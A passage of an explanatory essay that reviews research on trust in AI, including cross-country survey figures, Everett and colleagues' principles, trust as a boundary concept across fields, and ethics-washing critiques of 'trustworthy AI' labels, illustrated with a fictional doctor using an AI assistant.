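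Trust is also agent-specific, meaning that people don't trust all AI systems equally or for the same reasons. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person one kind of AI to consider. Of those asked about healthcare AI, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI used in hiring and promotion. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which the reasons for trust also varied. Trust in the AI behind Google Maps was more closely related to performance than to morality, and the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones.

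Trust in AI varies much more between countries than between uses of AI, which bears on the fifth principle, that trust is individually variable. In the survey, willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Everett and colleagues also cite a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries, in which average trust scores ranged from 47.39 out of 100 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia.

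The two sources disagree about Spain, which has the lowest average in the review but was one of the four most trusting advanced economies in the survey. The review had only eight studies from Spain and twelve from Malaysia, and those studies may have involved different systems and different kinds of people. Everett and colleagues themselves warn that comparisons between cultures can reflect biased samples or habits of answering. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, they may tick 5 where equally trusting people elsewhere tick 7. Researchers also have to show that a question measures the same thing in each culture, a property called measurement invariance. Without it, the gap between 47 and 80 might partly reflect differences in what "trust" means to the people answering.

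Two countries can have the same average trust in algorithms for different reasons. In one study, people in the United States and India trusted them about equally. But among the Americans, those who worried that algorithms overlook what makes a person unique trusted them less. A company that tried to win trust the same way in both countries could easily fail in one.

The last principle is that trust is strategically motivated, meaning that people may trust an AI because it suits them. People trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. In an experiment where people could gain by lying about the roll of a die, they were more dishonest when they could delegate the reporting to an opaque algorithm. Everett and colleagues say that researchers have studied this principle less than the others.

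The dice players may not have trusted the algorithm in any ordinary sense. They may just have wanted to avoid lying themselves. Under the contractual definition, though, they could have trusted it to cheat for them. If it was good at cheating, that trust could even have been warranted, so warranted trust can serve a bad purpose.

The six principles don't settle whether the fictional doctor trusts the assistant. Everett and colleagues accept several meanings of trust and ask researchers to say which they are using. Each claim about the doctor can then be measured by its own method, but this leaves open which claim the hospital should act on. The principles do help against deception, because they distinguish deserving trust from getting it, and Everett and colleagues think deserving it matters more. They also admit that companies could use research on what increases trust to design systems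 that people trust more but that don't deserve it.

### One word for several fields

Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, go further and argue that a unified definition is nearly impossible. They propose treating trust as a boundary concept, a term loose enough for several fields to work with while each keeps its own meaning. They take the idea from a 1992 study of immunology by Ilana Löwy, titled "The strength of loose concepts". Each of the four fields they discuss would investigate something different about the doctor:

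| Field | What trust means | What to look at in the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Properties of a system that researchers can measure | The assistant's fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Sociology | A way to act without complete information | Whether past experience leads the doctor to go ahead without more checks |
| Philosophy | A moral expectation of someone who can answer for failures | Whether the doctor trusts the developers, since the doctor can only rely on the assistant |
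| Law | A condition for a working market, achieved by reducing risk | Whether the company has reduced the risks as the law requires |

Sociologists distinguish trust in a person from trust in the institution behind them. A patient may distrust a hospital but trust one of its doctors, and trust in an institution can extend to a stranger who represents it. The fictional doctor resembles the patient, but trusts a machine instead of a person.

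"Trustworthy AI" has a less precise legal meaning than its prominence in European policy suggests. According to Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, the word "trustworthiness" appears in only two of the AI Act's articles, one on the law's purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct. They also doubt that following the law is enough to create trust.

A boundary concept is not meant to settle disputed cases. A computer scientist could report that the assistant is trustworthy, a philosopher could reply that nobody can trust it, and both could be right in their own terms. Each field can measure or investigate its own version of the concept, but nobody can measure the shared one. Such a concept may be good enough for a research team whose members know they mean different things. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) could help such a team because it classifies research by who trusts what, on what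 basis, for what purpose and with what effect. If the computer scientist and the philosopher both answered those questions, they would discover that one was describing the assistant and the other the people who made it.

A loose definition of trust is more dangerous when only one side knows it is loose. In *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, Isaac (2025) distinguishes eight conceptions of trust by combining three choices. Trust can be moral or based on knowledge, it can concern an individual or a collective, and it can cover an AI's outputs alone or the whole process that produces them. Isaac thinks the only one that suits AI is knowledge-based trust in the whole system of people and technology, including how it produces its outputs. Developers may mean this when they call a product trustworthy, while users take it as a claim about the product's moral character.

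Isaac's preferred conception is incomplete, since a doctor deciding whether to operate tomorrow also needs to know whether to trust this particular diagnosis. But the warning about misunderstanding raises a serious concern about the boundary concept. A company's assistant could legitimately pass a set of technical tests, and the company could still mislead patients by advertising it as "trustworthy" and letting them conclude that it cares about them.

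### The ethics-washing objection

Critics suspect that the language of trustworthy AI often works this way. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Commission's expert group, accused its guidelines of ethics-washing, or using talk of ethics to appear responsible while avoiding real commitments. Everett and colleagues quote a description of such guidelines as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". They add that developers could misuse certification labels, much as companies put green labels on products that harm the environment.

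Lists of requirements are open to this charge partly because of a gap in the reasoning behind them. Purves, Sturm and Madock point out in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that those who draw up the lists have failed to explain why meeting the criteria makes an AI or its maker trustworthy. Without that explanation, it is hard to object when a company chooses criteria that its product already meets. Mehrotra and colleagues add that research on trustworthy AI largely neglects power. For example, a patient who has no other hospital to go to can do little with the information that an AI assistant has earned a label.

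Critics also charge that calling an AI trustworthy shifts responsibility from its developers to the machine, a form of "agency laundering". Some evidence suggests that AI can weaken people's sense of responsibility. In a simulated drone strike, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them, and in simulated flights, automated recommendations led people to make more errors. But these experiments compared people with and without such help, so they don't show whether the word "trustworthy" makes any difference. Researchers could test that by describing the same assistant as "trustworthy" to some people and "reliable" to others, then asking who should be held responsible for a missed tumour.

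The usual reply to critics of the idea is that people will keep talking about trust in AI anyway. Everett and colleagues call the idea "pragmatically indispensable" for understanding how people interact with AI, even if it is strictly speaking a mistake. Isaac thinks the word "trustworthiness" is too entrenched to change. This is a good reason for psychologists to keep studying trust in AI, since people's attitudes affect what they do. It is a much weaker reason for a regulator to certify AI as trustworthy, because people can talk about a property that a thing doesn't have.

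*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* replies more constructively by concentrating on cases where people's trust or distrust doesn't match what an AI deserves. A hospital that published the scans on which its doctors trusted an AI assistant too much would be hard to accuse of ethics-washing. Changing the vocabulary might help less. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues prefer "responsible AI", partly because "trustworthy" suggests a measurable property of the technology, but their term could just as easily suggest that the AI is responsible.

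Contracts could make it harder to shift responsibility if they named the people who have to keep them. Jacovi and colleagues chose the term "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A contract that reads "The assistant flags dangerous drug combinations" leaves open who has to act when the assistant fails. If the contract instead reads "The company will tell every hospital within a day if the assistant stops flagging a dangerous combination," the doctor can hold the company to account.
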